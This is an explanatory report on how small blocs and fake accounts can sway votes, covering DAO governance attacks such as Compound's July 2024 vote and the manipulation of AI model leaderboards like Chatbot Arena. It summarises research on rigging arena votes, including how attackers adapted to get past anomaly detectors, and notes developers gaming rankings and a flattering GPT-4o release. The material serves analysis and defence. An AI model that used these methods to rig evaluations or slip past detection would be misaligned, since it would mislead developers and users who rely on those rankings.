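People who do not want to vote can name a proxy to vote for them. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that abstaining has the same effect as dividing one's vote among everyone who does vote, in proportion to their voting power. If 500 honest people and 100 Sybils vote, each abstainer in effect gives a sixth of a vote to the Sybils. Naming a proxy lets people choose who receives their whole vote.

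*Safe Voting* also analyzes proxy voting. In the ideal case, every abstainer's vote passes to an honest voter who holds the same opinion. The count is then the same as if everyone had voted, so μ drops out of the condition and only the one-third limit on Sybils remains. If that limit is met, the result is safe even at 5% turnout.

That large improvement depends on three demanding assumptions. Every abstainer must have a proxy, although people who ignore a vote may also ignore a request to name one. At least one honest person on each side must vote, or some abstainers will have no voter who agrees with them. The proxies must also vote as the people they represent would have, on a question those people may never have considered.

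Above all, the proxies must not be Sybils. Suppose a share δ (delta) of the population are honest people who name a Sybil by mistake, while everyone else votes or has a faithful proxy. The two-situations argument then gives the condition

3σ + 4δ < 1

A misdirected vote reduces the safety margin twice as much as an abstention. An opponent who abstains takes one vote away from the honest side, but an opponent who delegates to a fake proxy also adds one to the attacker's side. If 5% of accounts are Sybils, the organiser can tolerate abstention by up to 42.5% of the population, but misdirected votes from only about 21%. A proxy system that attracts many careless delegations can therefore be less safe than one in which the same people abstain.

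Attackers have a reason to seek those delegations. *Effects of Vote Delegation in Blockchains* (2024) notes that a large token holder may spread tokens over several unconnected wallets to attract more delegated votes. Delegation therefore makes Sybils useful even in organisations that allot votes by token. Organisers can accept only wallets that existed before they announced the vote. They can also require wallets to register before the exact voting rules are public, as Project Catalyst does on the Cardano blockchain. Neither measure would stop an attacker who had prepared the wallets well in advance.

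### Blocs of real people

The theory divides participants into Sybils and honest people, with no separate category for blocs. Members of a real bloc who sincerely want an outcome count as honest voters, and their wishes count towards the honest majority. The stricter limit already protects against them, because it covers the case in which every supporter votes and every abstainer is an opponent. Below that limit, a minority cannot pass a proposal however well it organises.

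The milder limit offers no such protection. Its calculation assumes that people abstain at random, which is false when a bloc brings its own supporters to the polls. In the earlier example, a proposal passed by 26,000 votes to 24,000 against the wishes of 600,000 people. There were no Sybils, so an organiser who assumed random abstention would have added no virtual votes and accepted the result. Most voluntary AI feedback has turnout far below 50%, so it could meet only the milder limit, which does not account for organised minorities.

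People who are bribed or threatened into voting against their own wishes have the same effect as honest people whose proxy is a Sybil, so each of them does more damage than a fake account. Identity checks would not find them because they are real people.

The theory also assumes that the right answer is what most honest people want. This assumption suits a question of preference, such as how formal a chatbot should be, better than a question of fact. If voters judge a fact independently and some are more reliable than others, the best rule gives the reliable ones more weight. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* proves that voters could produce those weights if each withheld the right part of their vote. Abstention may therefore improve the ratings on a subject, but only if the people who abstain know little about it.

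### Unknown numbers

An organiser who sets a threshold must first estimate σ, the share of voters who are fake. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for instance through their social media profiles, and adding a margin for error. If 10 of 200 sampled accounts are fake, the estimate is 5%, but the true figure could be 8%. Allowing for 8% would raise the threshold from 52.5% to 54% with full participation. A larger sample would reduce the margin for error, but it would not correct for fakes that the checkers mistake for real people, which are more common now that chatbots can write convincing profiles.

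Low turnout also means that the organiser has to sample the accounts that voted rather than all accounts. Suppose 50,000 of a million accounts are Sybils and all of them vote, while only 5% of the 950,000 honest people do. The honest people cast 47,500 votes, so Sybils have a majority. An organiser who sampled all accounts would correctly find that 5% are fake, but would not learn that those accounts cast most of the votes.

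To apply the stricter limit, the organiser must also know μ, which requires knowing who is entitled to vote. For a chatbot, the electorate could be everyone with an account, everyone who used it that month, or everyone affected by its answers. Unused accounts add to measured abstention without representing people who might object. Excluding them makes the vote look safer, but an operator who wanted a particular result could exclude too many accounts.

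### When the status quo is harmful

A safe rule protects people only from unwanted change. In the example with 300 virtual votes, suppose 500 honest people vote for a proposal, while 200 honest people and the 100 Sybils vote against it. Once the organiser adds the virtual votes against the proposal, it loses by 600 to 500. At least 500 of the 900 honest people wanted the proposal, so its defeat counts as capture, which the safe rule made possible.

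The bias towards the status quo does little harm when a decision can wait, but it matters more when a system is already hurting people. The flattering version of GPT-4o became the status quo when OpenAI launched it. OpenAI could start withdrawing it within days because the company didn't need a vote. A rule that required a large majority of users to agree would have made that version harder to withdraw.

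An organiser can shift the burden of winning a supermajority to a new model's supporters by making approval temporary, so that the model is withdrawn after a month unless voters renew it. This guards against a harmful launch, but it also gives a hostile bloc a regular chance to remove a good model. The default can decide the result before anyone votes, and the theory doesn't determine who should set it.

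### Ratings with no status quo

Some AI feedback fits the theory easily. When a company uses ratings to decide whether to replace its current model, that model is the status quo. For a Community Note, the status quo is that X does not publish it.

The theory also covers votes on a number, provided the number has a current value. Suppose users vote on how many minutes a chatbot should talk to a child before suggesting a break, and the present setting is 60. Shahaf and colleagues start from the median, the value with half the votes above it and half below. If the median is above 60 and up to 10% of the votes may be fake, the organiser removes the highest 10% and takes the median again. If the new median is still above 60, it becomes the setting. Otherwise the setting stays at 60. The same steps apply in reverse for a decrease. When everyone votes, Sybils cannot move the setting beyond the median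 of the honest votes, and honest voters can still change it as long as Sybils make up less than a third of voters.

This method needs a current value to start from. A newly written answer has none when it receives its first ratings, and neither does a new model on a public leaderboard. In these cases a single fake vote can move the median, and the organiser cannot tell whether it moved up or down. Averages have the further problem that every extra vote shifts them, so even one fake has an effect.

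An operator can give each answer a neutral starting score by adding virtual ratings, half of them positive. If 8 of 10 users like an answer, three fake dislikes cut its approval from 80% to about 62%. With ten virtual ratings added, the same three fakes cut it from 65% to about 57%. The attack has less than half the effect, but honest ratings also count for less, so an answer that 80% of its raters liked scores only 65% even before the attack. On a subject with only one or two real ratings, the score would mostly reflect the neutral value the operator chose.

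## How have small groups won votes in token-governed organisations?

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) show what happens when most people abstain and there is something worth taking. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, puts the combined funds of DAOs at more than $30 billion. Many DAOs pay out money automatically when a vote passes. Blockchains record each vote and its time, so outsiders can work out afterwards how a small group won.

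### From proposal to payment

A DAO usually runs software, such as a lending service, and controls a fund called a treasury. Its members hold governance tokens, which anyone can buy on an exchange, much like company shares. A member with enough tokens can submit a proposal with the code that would carry it out. After a delay, the software takes a snapshot of how many votes each person holds, and voting opens for several days. A proposal that wins a majority and meets the quorum then waits through a second delay, called a timelock, before its code runs. Forum discussions and trial polls often take place before a proposal is submitted, but a proposer can usually skip them.

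Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service, is a typical token-governed organisation. *Blockchain Governance* (Falk, Pathan and colleagues, 2024) gives its main rules. A proposer needs 25,000 COMP, the service's token. Voting lasts three days, with a delay of about two days before it and another after it. To pass, a proposal needs a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour, which is 4% of the 10 million tokens.

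Compound and many other DAOs also require holders to assign their tokens to a voter, called a delegate, before the snapshot. Holders can name themselves, but anyone who hasn't named a delegate by then cannot vote on that proposal, even if they later learn that it is dangerous.

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries. Half of them hold votes off the blockchain and rely on trusted people to carry out the result, so their payments are not automatic.

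### How many tokens vote

Feichtinger and colleagues averaged turnout over the last five votes up to March 2024 in each of 26 DAOs, and found that about 5% of all tokens were used to vote. Turnout ranged from 0.1% at Braintrust to 47% at Curve. In the 20 DAOs that required delegation, delegates voted with an average of 34% of the tokens delegated to them. Falk and colleagues found similar rates in four large DAOs up to the end of 2022, from 3.2% at Aave to 7.7% at Compound.

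These percentages make members look more apathetic than they are, because some tokens cannot vote. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that in January 2023 a single contract held about 61% of the tokens of ENS, which runs a naming service, for release over several years. Voting on a blockchain also requires a fee, which matters most to people with few tokens. Pahari and colleagues found that more people voted in free trial polls at the exchange Uniswap than in its binding votes, although the binding votes drew more tokens.

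More recent votes at Compound show how quickly turnout can change. In September 2025, members rejected a plan to earn interest on treasury tokens by 679,050 votes to 491,250, with 30,000 abstentions, according to Tally, a website that tracks DAO votes (*Extension of the COMP Yield Strategy*, 2025). Members voted with about 12% of all tokens. Supporters submitted the plan again 16 days later, and it passed by 407,110 to zero with 4% turnout (Tally, *Resubmission*, 2025). The vote count doesn't show whether the opponents changed their minds or missed the second vote.

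*Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how abstention helps large holders. If half of all tokens vote and the smaller holders favour a proposal by two to one, large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can defeat it. By the same arithmetic, they would need only about 1.3% if 5% of tokens voted.

A few people could often decide the outcome even at full turnout, because they own or represent so many tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues (2023) found that fewer than ten delegates held most of the voting power in 17 of 21 DAOs. In the four DAOs that Falk and colleagues studied, the three or four largest voters could decide almost every vote if they agreed. Large voters do not always agree. In February 2023 the investment firm a16z, one of the largest holders at Uniswap, opposed a plan to expand to another blockchain. The plan passed with the help of several delegates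 to whom a16z had lent votes.

### The Compound vote of July 2024

In May 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a pseudonymous trader, Humpy, asked Compound to move 92,000 COMP from its treasury into an investment vault the group had designed. Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, warned that the proposer and five recent backers controlled 325,333 votes, which was 81% of the number a proposal needs in favour. Haig's *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack* reports that 88% of the nearly 807,000 votes cast were against the proposal, and that Humpy cancelled it.

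The group tried again in mid-July and lost (Tally, *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP*, 2024). The day after that vote closed, the group submitted a third proposal, this time for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. It passed, and The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024) gives the final vote count.

| Vote | COMP requested | For | Against |
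|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 92,000 | about 97,000 | about 710,000 |
| Mid-July 2024 | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,660 |
| Late July 2024 | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 |

Pahari and colleagues traced 29 accounts that had acquired 563,790 COMP through four exchanges over about four months. The group also borrowed 118,089 COMP through Compound's own lending service. If the group voted with all 681,879 of these tokens, everyone else cast only 312 of the votes in favour of the proposal.

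The group held back most of its votes until the end. With 34 minutes left, the proposal had about 118,600 votes, almost the same as in mid-July and far below the 400,000 it needed. Another 563,591 votes in favour then arrived, more than 82% of the final total in favour, with the last coming eight minutes before voting closed. The proposal passed by 48,555 votes.

Pahari and colleagues explain the result partly by voter apathy. They write that fewer people voted against each new attempt, probably because they expected it to fail like the others. Protos' *Compound DAO asleep at the wheel as $25M governance ‘attack’ passes* likewise suggests that repeated proposals wore down the opposition. The official counts only partly support this. Opposition fell by about 130,000 votes after May but then rose by about 55,000 in the final vote. Fatigue may still have mattered, because the opposition in May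 would have defeated the final proposal.

Votes in favour changed much more, rising by more than 560,000 within a week. Forum members had suspected the group of holding about 325,000 tokens, less than half the true number. The opponents cast nearly twice as many votes as the group was suspected of holding, so they had reason to think they would win.

Turnout was also high by Compound's standards, at about 13% of all tokens, compared with an average of 7.7% in the earlier votes that Falk and colleagues studied. The votes against amounted to 6.3% of all tokens, not far below that average.

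Even so, a few more voters could have stopped the proposal. Figures that Feichtinger and colleagues collected in March 2024 imply that Compound's delegates held about 2.3 million votes. If that was still true in July, and few of those votes belonged to the Golden Boys, more than 1.6 million went unused. About 3% of those unused votes would have reversed the result. In *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues were less hopeful about help from the other large holders. These were exchanges, investment firms and other organisations that hadn't delegated their tokens, sometimes for legal or security reasons, so they could not have joined the vote at the last minute.

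### How the dispute ended

The money never left the treasury. The timelock gave Compound two days to respond, and about an hour after the vote closed, a contributor submitted a counterproposal that would let the organisation take away the Golden Boys' voting power. Its snapshot of voting power would be taken before the group could vote with the 499,000 new tokens.

According to Haig's *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers*, Compound's head of business development then offered Humpy a deal. If Humpy cancelled the proposal by the end of 29 July, Compound's growth team would put forward a scheme to pay 30% of the service's reserves to people who locked up their COMP. Otherwise Compound would go ahead with the counterproposal. Humpy accepted, and The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024) confirmed the cancellation on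 30 July. Blockworks' *Token Transparency* (2026) reports that the payment scheme had still not launched two years later.

Humpy denied trying to steal anything and pointed out that the vault allowed only certain actions. The trading firm Wintermute replied that Compound could not withdraw its money unless the Golden Boys cooperated. It is also debatable whether the vote was capture, since all the tokens used were eligible and most of the votes were in favour. Nobody knows what the owners of the other 87% of tokens wanted, though active delegates and security advisers were strongly opposed.

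Compound later gave a group of trusted members the power to cancel malicious proposals. The group shares control of a multisig, a digital wallet whose transactions need approval from several of its holders. Tally's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025) shows that the power expired on 17 February 2025 and that nobody submitted a renewal until 26 March. According to Tally, it briefly lapsed again that September. In February 2026 members extended the power to 2030 through the Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026).

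### When nobody else votes

Apathy better explains what happened at Synthetify, a project on the Solana blockchain. Its DAO had been inactive since December 2022. Feichtinger and colleagues describe how an attacker bought more tokens than the three largest holders had and submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months. Nobody else voted on any of them. In October 2023 the attacker passed another proposal, which contained code to take the organisation's funds. Each vote lasted seven days, so members could have objected if they had been watching.

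The investment project Indexed Finance had lost most of its following after a theft in 2021, but its DAO still controlled some valuable tokens. On 16 November 2023 an attacker bought voting tokens, proposed to take control of the funds, voted and sold the voting tokens, all within ten hours. One of the founders appealed for help, and members narrowly defeated the proposal. A proposer had to keep a minimum holding, so anyone could also have cancelled the proposal once the attacker had sold the tokens, but nobody did.

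The founder's appeal had defeated the first attack, but six days later a different attacker bought more tokens, and the opponents did not have enough votes to win again. By then, members were already voting on a plan to lock the funds permanently so that neither they nor an attacker could use them. The second attacker had bought tokens too late to vote on the plan and, likely to get nothing, withdrew in exchange for about $10,000. To prevent another attack, members then gave up direct control of the funds to a multisig held by former contributors.

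### When the votes are borrowed

In April 2022 an attacker used a flash loan of about $1 billion to win a vote at Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency intended to hold a steady value. A flash loan needs no security because the borrower receives and repays the money within a single blockchain transaction. The loan gave the attacker two-thirds of the votes, enough to use an emergency procedure that carried out proposals immediately. Higher turnout would not have prevented this. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the attack caused about $182 million in damage and earned the attacker about $76 million.

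Someone with two-thirds of all votes wins even if everyone else votes against them. Members couldn't respond in time either, because the attacker borrowed the votes and took the money in the same transaction. A delay between the proposal and the start of voting prevents this kind of attack, since the borrower must repay a flash loan long before voting begins. The delay would not have stopped the Compound group, which acquired its tokens over several months.

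People who do vote can also be misled. In May 2023 the members of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, approved a proposal that looked almost identical to one they had accepted before. After the vote, the proposal's author replaced its code with a version that could withdraw the organisation's tokens. Higher turnout would have helped only if some of the additional voters had read the code closely enough to notice how it differed from the earlier proposal.

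### What it costs to buy a result

Falk and colleagues estimated how much an attacker would have had to spend on tokens to reverse each past vote at Aave, Compound, Lido and Uniswap. They used the token prices at the time and assumed that nobody else would change their vote. Most proposals would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to reverse, despite turnout of around 5%, because the organisations were so valuable that even a few percent of their tokens was expensive.

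The Compound group needed much less. Its opponents' 633,636 votes were worth about $30 million at July 2024 prices. The difference is partly because Falk and colleagues studied votes that mostly passed by wide margins, since trial polls had already removed many unpopular proposals. Reversing a near-unanimous decision takes more votes than winning a close one.

An attack can cost less than the purchase price of the tokens, since the buyer can sell them afterwards. The 563,790 COMP that the group acquired through exchanges were worth about $27 million. COMP fell by nearly 7% in the day after the vote, a loss of around $2 million on those tokens. An attacker who borrows tokens avoids the risk of a fall in price, but must pay interest and put up other assets as security.

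The number of tokens available matters as well as their price. Feichtinger and colleagues checked how many tokens a buyer could obtain on Uniswap, where people trade directly through software. At the end of March 2024, the COMP on offer there equalled only 15% of the average Compound vote. The researchers warned that this measure left out exchanges run by companies. The Golden Boys got most of their tokens through four such exchanges.

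Whether an attack would be profitable depends on what the treasury holds. The DAO's own tokens would probably lose much of their value after a theft, so the treasury's other assets matter most. Suppose members have delegated tokens worth $100 million. A group that owns just over half of them would lose about $50 million if the price fell to zero, but it could still profit from looting the treasury if the other assets were worth more than that. At a DAO called Ampleforth, those assets were worth about five times as much as all the delegated tokens, while Uniswap's treasury held only its own token.

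In six of the 26 DAOs, at least one account held more tokens than all members together had delegated. Its owner could have taken control by delegating those tokens before a vote. Feichtinger and colleagues do not report that any of these owners did so. A person with that many tokens has a lot to lose if the organisation fails, and this may protect it better than the other members' votes do.

### What trusted people can prevent

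Pahari and colleagues reviewed the 28 incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues collected and judged that better voting rules could have prevented 16 of them. Six of the 16 exploited programming errors, and in the other ten an attacker acquired tokens to win a vote. Five of those ten attacks failed, and in each case a trusted person or group had the power to block the proposal. Yuan Finance also had someone with a veto who did not use it, and the attack succeeded.

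The pattern suggests that oversight matters more than turnout, but ten cases are too few to show how much more. Indexed Finance also doesn't quite fit the pattern, because ordinary voters defeated the first attempt there. Organisations that appoint someone to watch for attacks may be better run in other ways too. A list of known attacks also leaves out any that a veto deterred.

Pahari and colleagues found that 15 of the 48 DAOs had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal after it passed. Seven of those, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, had all three weaknesses seen at Compound: people could buy votes on the open market, cast them at the last minute and face no veto.

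Last-minute voting was possible in 44 of the 48 DAOs. Lido, which pools members' cryptocurrency to earn interest, allows only votes against a proposal on the final day, so a bloc must reveal its support while opponents can still respond. Some other DAOs extend the vote if the proposal reaches its quorum late. The game project Illuvium hides all votes until the end. Pahari and colleagues think a rule like Lido's would probably have saved Compound. It would have given opponents a day to find 48,556 more votes among delegates who had not yet voted.

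A veto is simpler, but it gives a few people power over everyone else. At Venus, another lending service, most of the votes cast supported a proposal to take control of the treasury, but the person or group with the veto cancelled it. This kept the money safe but overruled the vote, and the same power could block a proposal that members had good reason to want.

Some arrangements give away less power. The ENS organisation assigned 4 million votes to a contract that can only vote against proposals. NounsDAO, which manages a fund for its members, allowed a large group of dissatisfied members to leave with their share of the money. That protects a minority without letting it block the majority, but it works only when the members can divide what they own, so it wouldn't help people who disagree about the rules of a lending service.

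Compound also strengthened its defenders by lending 300,000 treasury votes to chosen delegates in August 2024, six times the margin of the disputed vote. In September 2025 members rejected a proposal to take them back, with nearly 70% of the votes against it, according to DL News' *Compound DAO rejects proposal to recall $13m voting power from special delegates* (2025). Delegates who had received some of the tokens were among those voting to keep them. One delegate called the arrangement a "bulwark against DAO capture". Critics argued in Tally's *Recall of COMP Delegated via the Delegate Race* (2025) that people should have to risk their own money to gain votes. Humpy, whom the loans were meant to guard against, also supported the recall.

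### Token votes and AI feedback

People who attack a DAO buy their votes, usually to take its treasury. Attacking a model-ranking website may cost far less than $27 million, because an attacker can use a thousand free accounts. The attacker also has less reason to hold back, since they own nothing that would lose value if the rankings became useless. But the reward is less direct. It would have to come from something like extra sales for a model that had risen in the rankings, or from chatbot answers that favoured a political cause.

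The Synthetify attack is probably the closest parallel to ratings on a rare subject. The attacker succeeded because nobody was paying attention, and a bloc could exploit the same inattention to chatbot answers that receive ten ratings a month. DAO members can at least inspect the votes, which is how Lewellen spotted the accounts behind the first Compound proposal. Outsiders usually cannot see a chatbot's ratings, so the company's own staff would have to notice the problem.

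AI companies already have the veto that Compound added after its disputed vote, because they choose which feedback to act on. Neither a bloc nor an honest majority of the public can force them to act. The veto also works only if someone uses it, and OpenAI did not stop the flattering version of GPT-4o before its release. A company can create a kind of timelock by testing each newly trained model before release, especially on subjects where the ratings have suddenly changed.

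## Can a few voters change public rankings of AI models?

Voting on a model-ranking website doesn't require buying tokens. Chatbot Arena, the best known of these sites, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. It later became a company called LMArena and has been called Arena since early 2026. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). A high place on its leaderboard is useful publicity, so AI developers have a reason to care how people vote.

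### How votes become scores

A visitor compares the two unnamed models' answers and picks the better one or calls a tie, and the site then reveals the names. Arena's *FAQ* says that only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, and it invites people to vote as often as they like.

Each model has a score R. The predicted chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

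This is the formula that companies use for reward models, written on a different scale. Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model that is 100 points ahead has a 64% chance.

At first the site updated the scores after every vote. The winner gained a fixed number of points multiplied by its predicted chance of losing, and the loser lost the same amount, so an upset moved the scores more than an expected result. Suppose the fixed number is 4, and a model with 1,400 points beats one with 1,500. The winner had a 36% chance of winning, so it gains 4 × 0.64, or about 2.6 points. If the favourite had won, it would have gained only 1.4.

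The site later switched to the Bradley–Terry method, which recalculates all the scores together to find the set that makes the recorded votes most likely. If there were only two models and A had won 510 of their 1,000 comparisons, A would lead by 7 points. One extra vote for B would cut the lead to 6.6 points, and 20 extra votes would erase it. With many models, a vote also slightly changes the scores of models that weren't in the comparison, because beating A counts for more if A is strong.

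### Why millions of votes give little protection

On 22 November 2026 the site's main text leaderboard was based on 9,241,799 votes and listed 427 models (Arena, 2026). Each vote compares two models, so the average model had taken part in about 43,000 comparisons. There are about 91,000 possible pairs of models, so the average pair had received only around 100 votes. New models have the fewest votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard.

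The scores are also very close. The top two models had 1,527 and 1,520 points, and the models in sixth to tenth place were within 3 points of one another. A 7-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader in about 51 of 100 comparisons with the runner-up. If only those comparisons counted, a bloc could erase the lead by adding two votes for the runner-up for every 100 honest votes. In Arena's software category, which had over 3 million votes, the top two models were one point apart, a lead of about 3 votes in every 1,000 comparisons between them.

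More honest votes make the scores more precise, but they don't widen the gap between two models that people like about equally. The number of votes a bloc needs does grow in proportion to the total. Lifting a model that people clearly like less is much harder. A model 100 points behind would lose by 64 votes to 36, so a bloc would have to add 28 votes for every 100 honest ones to draw level. A small bloc is therefore more likely to reorder models of similar quality than to put a poor one first.

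### Two simulated attacks

In 2025, two groups of researchers estimated how many votes an attacker would need to change a model's ranking. Both worked offline with about 1.7 million past votes, so neither changed the real leaderboard. To favour one model, an attacker must first identify its answers, and both groups showed that voters can often do this even though the models' names are hidden.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) added votes for or against a chosen model until it reached a target rank. They assumed that the attacker recognised the model 95% of the time. The table shows what it took to move each of four leading models into first place.

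| Model | Starting place | Existing votes | Added votes | Comparisons opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2nd | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd | 77,509 | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4th | 19,307 | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The 696 votes for Gemini were only 0.04% of all votes on the site, but 3.5% of the votes on that model. Weaker models usually had fewer votes, and their rankings were easier to change. LLaMA-13B, in last place, rose four places with 381 votes.

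The numbers in the last column are much larger because the site chooses the models at random. Gemini appeared in only about one comparison in 65, and the simulated attacker did not vote in the others. Opening 45,000 comparisons leaves far more evidence for the site to notice than casting 696 votes.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. Because the site calculates all the scores together, a vote on two other models can help the one the attacker favours. The attacker therefore used every comparison, and hundreds of new votes were enough to raise a model's rank. The gap between this figure and the "roughly a thousand votes" reported by Huang, Nasr and colleagues is larger than it looks, because Min and colleagues counted every comparison, while Huang, Nasr and colleagues counted only votes in comparisons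 where the attacker had spotted the chosen model.

Larger gains took many more votes. With 20,000 votes, the more efficient attack raised models by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for an attacker who acted only when the favoured model appeared. The models in these tests typically started around 92nd out of 129, so the results are weaker evidence about the top of the leaderboard. Min and colleagues also ran a smaller simulation, with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, under conditions closer to the real site's. Attackers with the past voting records raised models by 5 places on average, and those with only the published scores raised them by 3.

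Honest votes that arrived during the attack made little difference. Even 100,000 of them reduced the gain in rank by only about one place. This small effect is less surprising given that they added only about 7% to the 1.5 million votes already in the simulation.

### First place can depend on two votes

A ranking can be fragile even when nobody attacks it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the few that most influenced the result. Removing two of them changed which version of GPT-4 ranked first. The version that moved up from second place had lost both of those votes to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have an unusually large effect on the scores.

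Whoever cast those two votes decided which model came first, whether they were careless, had unusual taste or wanted to affect the ranking. They could hardly have known this at the time, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Voters also cannot delete other people's votes, so they could not use this as an attack. The two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied, so someone choosing between them would have lost little by trusting the wrong ranking.

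Other rankings were somewhat harder to change. Changing the leader required removing 18 of 10,501 votes in a web design ranking and 61 of 24,469 in an AI search ranking. Rankings outside AI and online voting can be fragile too: the same method changed the top team in a basketball ranking by removing only 17 of nearly 110,000 games. The most robust ranking was MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements, or 2.7%. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions are likely reasons. MT-bench also covered only six models, which leaves fewer chances for a near-tie.

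Careless voting can also change the rankings. Huang, Shen and colleagues describe an earlier case study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random choices moved two models by up to five places.

### What the defences cost

Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported the first attack to the platform in August 2024 and then worked with its developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and a further bot test (Huang, Nasr and colleagues). To compare such measures, the researchers estimated the cost of an attack as

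(N/m) × a + N × c + d

where N is the number of actions the attacker takes, m is the number allowed per account, a is the price of an account, c is the cost of each action, and d is the one-off cost of preparation. With no defences, a single account is enough and the whole attack costs about $440, nearly all of it for preparation.

The formula shows why logins and limits work best together. An attack is expensive only if it requires many accounts and each account costs money. If accounts cost $1 and each is limited to 100 comparisons, moving Gemini from second to first would take 450 accounts, or $450. With a limit of 10, it would cost $4,500. These prices are illustrative, but they suggest that a login with a generous limit would not deter a company that wanted publicity.

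These defenses also affect honest voters. Most already have an email address to log in with, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently when they are no longer anonymous. They suggest setting the limit on each user's activity at the median user's level, which would restrict up to half of the honest users. A bot test before every vote adds a small cost for the attacker but also delays everyone else, and people who came out of curiosity may not bother to complete it.

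Rejecting repeated prompts, or giving them less weight, may be more effective. The researchers estimate that this would cost an attacker about $2.20 per action, or $99,000 for the 45,000 comparisons in the Gemini example. The more efficient attack needs far fewer comparisons, so it would probably still be much cheaper. The rule would also discount votes from honest people who happened to ask a common question.

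A site can also look for suspicious voters. Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested a method that compares each person's votes with what the scores predict and flags patterns that an honest voter would produce less than 1% of the time. It caught a naive attacker but missed one who had adapted to it. Adding random errors to the published scores made the adapted attacker easier to catch, but it also made the leaderboard less accurate. Min and colleagues got similar results with their own attack. After the attacker adapted, the check caught only 20% of cases, and the attack kept more than 85% of its effect.

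Min and colleagues also tried discarding individual votes that looked unlikely. Under their strictest setting, the site ignored a vote whenever a model with more than a 70% chance of winning lost. The more efficient attacks still gained six or seven places. The rule would also throw out many sincere votes. If 28% of people really prefer the weaker model of a pair, ignoring them all makes the favourite appear to win every time. The rule would probably have removed the two upsets that decided first place in the GPT-4 example, even if both voters were sincere.

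None of these measures can stop someone with enough money to hire real people. A login would not stop hired voters, because they would be a bloc of real people rather than Sybils. Huang, Nasr and colleagues accept this limit and aim only to make attacks more expensive.

### Safeguards and known manipulation

The platform told Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes no organised attack either, but it records new safeguards. In September 2025 the site began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, mainly to exclude those who vote arbitrarily. In January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently, including one for answers that reveal a model's identity. The rankings barely changed, which could mean either that there was little rigging or that the filters missed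 it.

Outsiders may now be less able to check the rankings. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025. In the April 2026 policy, it promises to publish only some of the site's data, although the ranking code is still public.

Arena also collects votes from people who did not come to vote. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two models, and in May it started counting the resulting votes. This brought in many more votes, but they had their own biases. For example, people favoured the answer on the left, so Arena had to adjust the scores.

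The documented cases of gaming involve AI developers rather than voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical error of 5 points, the highest would be about 10 points too high on average, which is more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, if the site had capacity.

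Meta also entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to voters. In an April 2025 statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the platform said that Meta should have made this clearer. The platform published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the publicly released version, and changed its policies. Since September 2025, it has also labelled scores from anonymous pre-release testing "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model.

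## Can a few raters decide which crowd-written notes are shown?

On X, volunteers decide which Community Notes appear beneath misleading posts, and a note needs support from people who usually disagree. Millions of people may see a note, whereas visitors to a model-ranking website mostly judge AI answers that nobody else will read. AI programs now write more than half of the notes that appear, so the volunteers oversee what AI tells other users.

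### Who writes the notes

X began accepting notes from AI programs in September 2025. Two months later, CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported that eight such programs wrote about 10% of notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (June 2026) reports that 24 active AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes in the first seven months. X displayed 18.0% of the AI-written notes and 8.9% of the human-written ones, so AI wrote roughly 14% of the notes the public saw.

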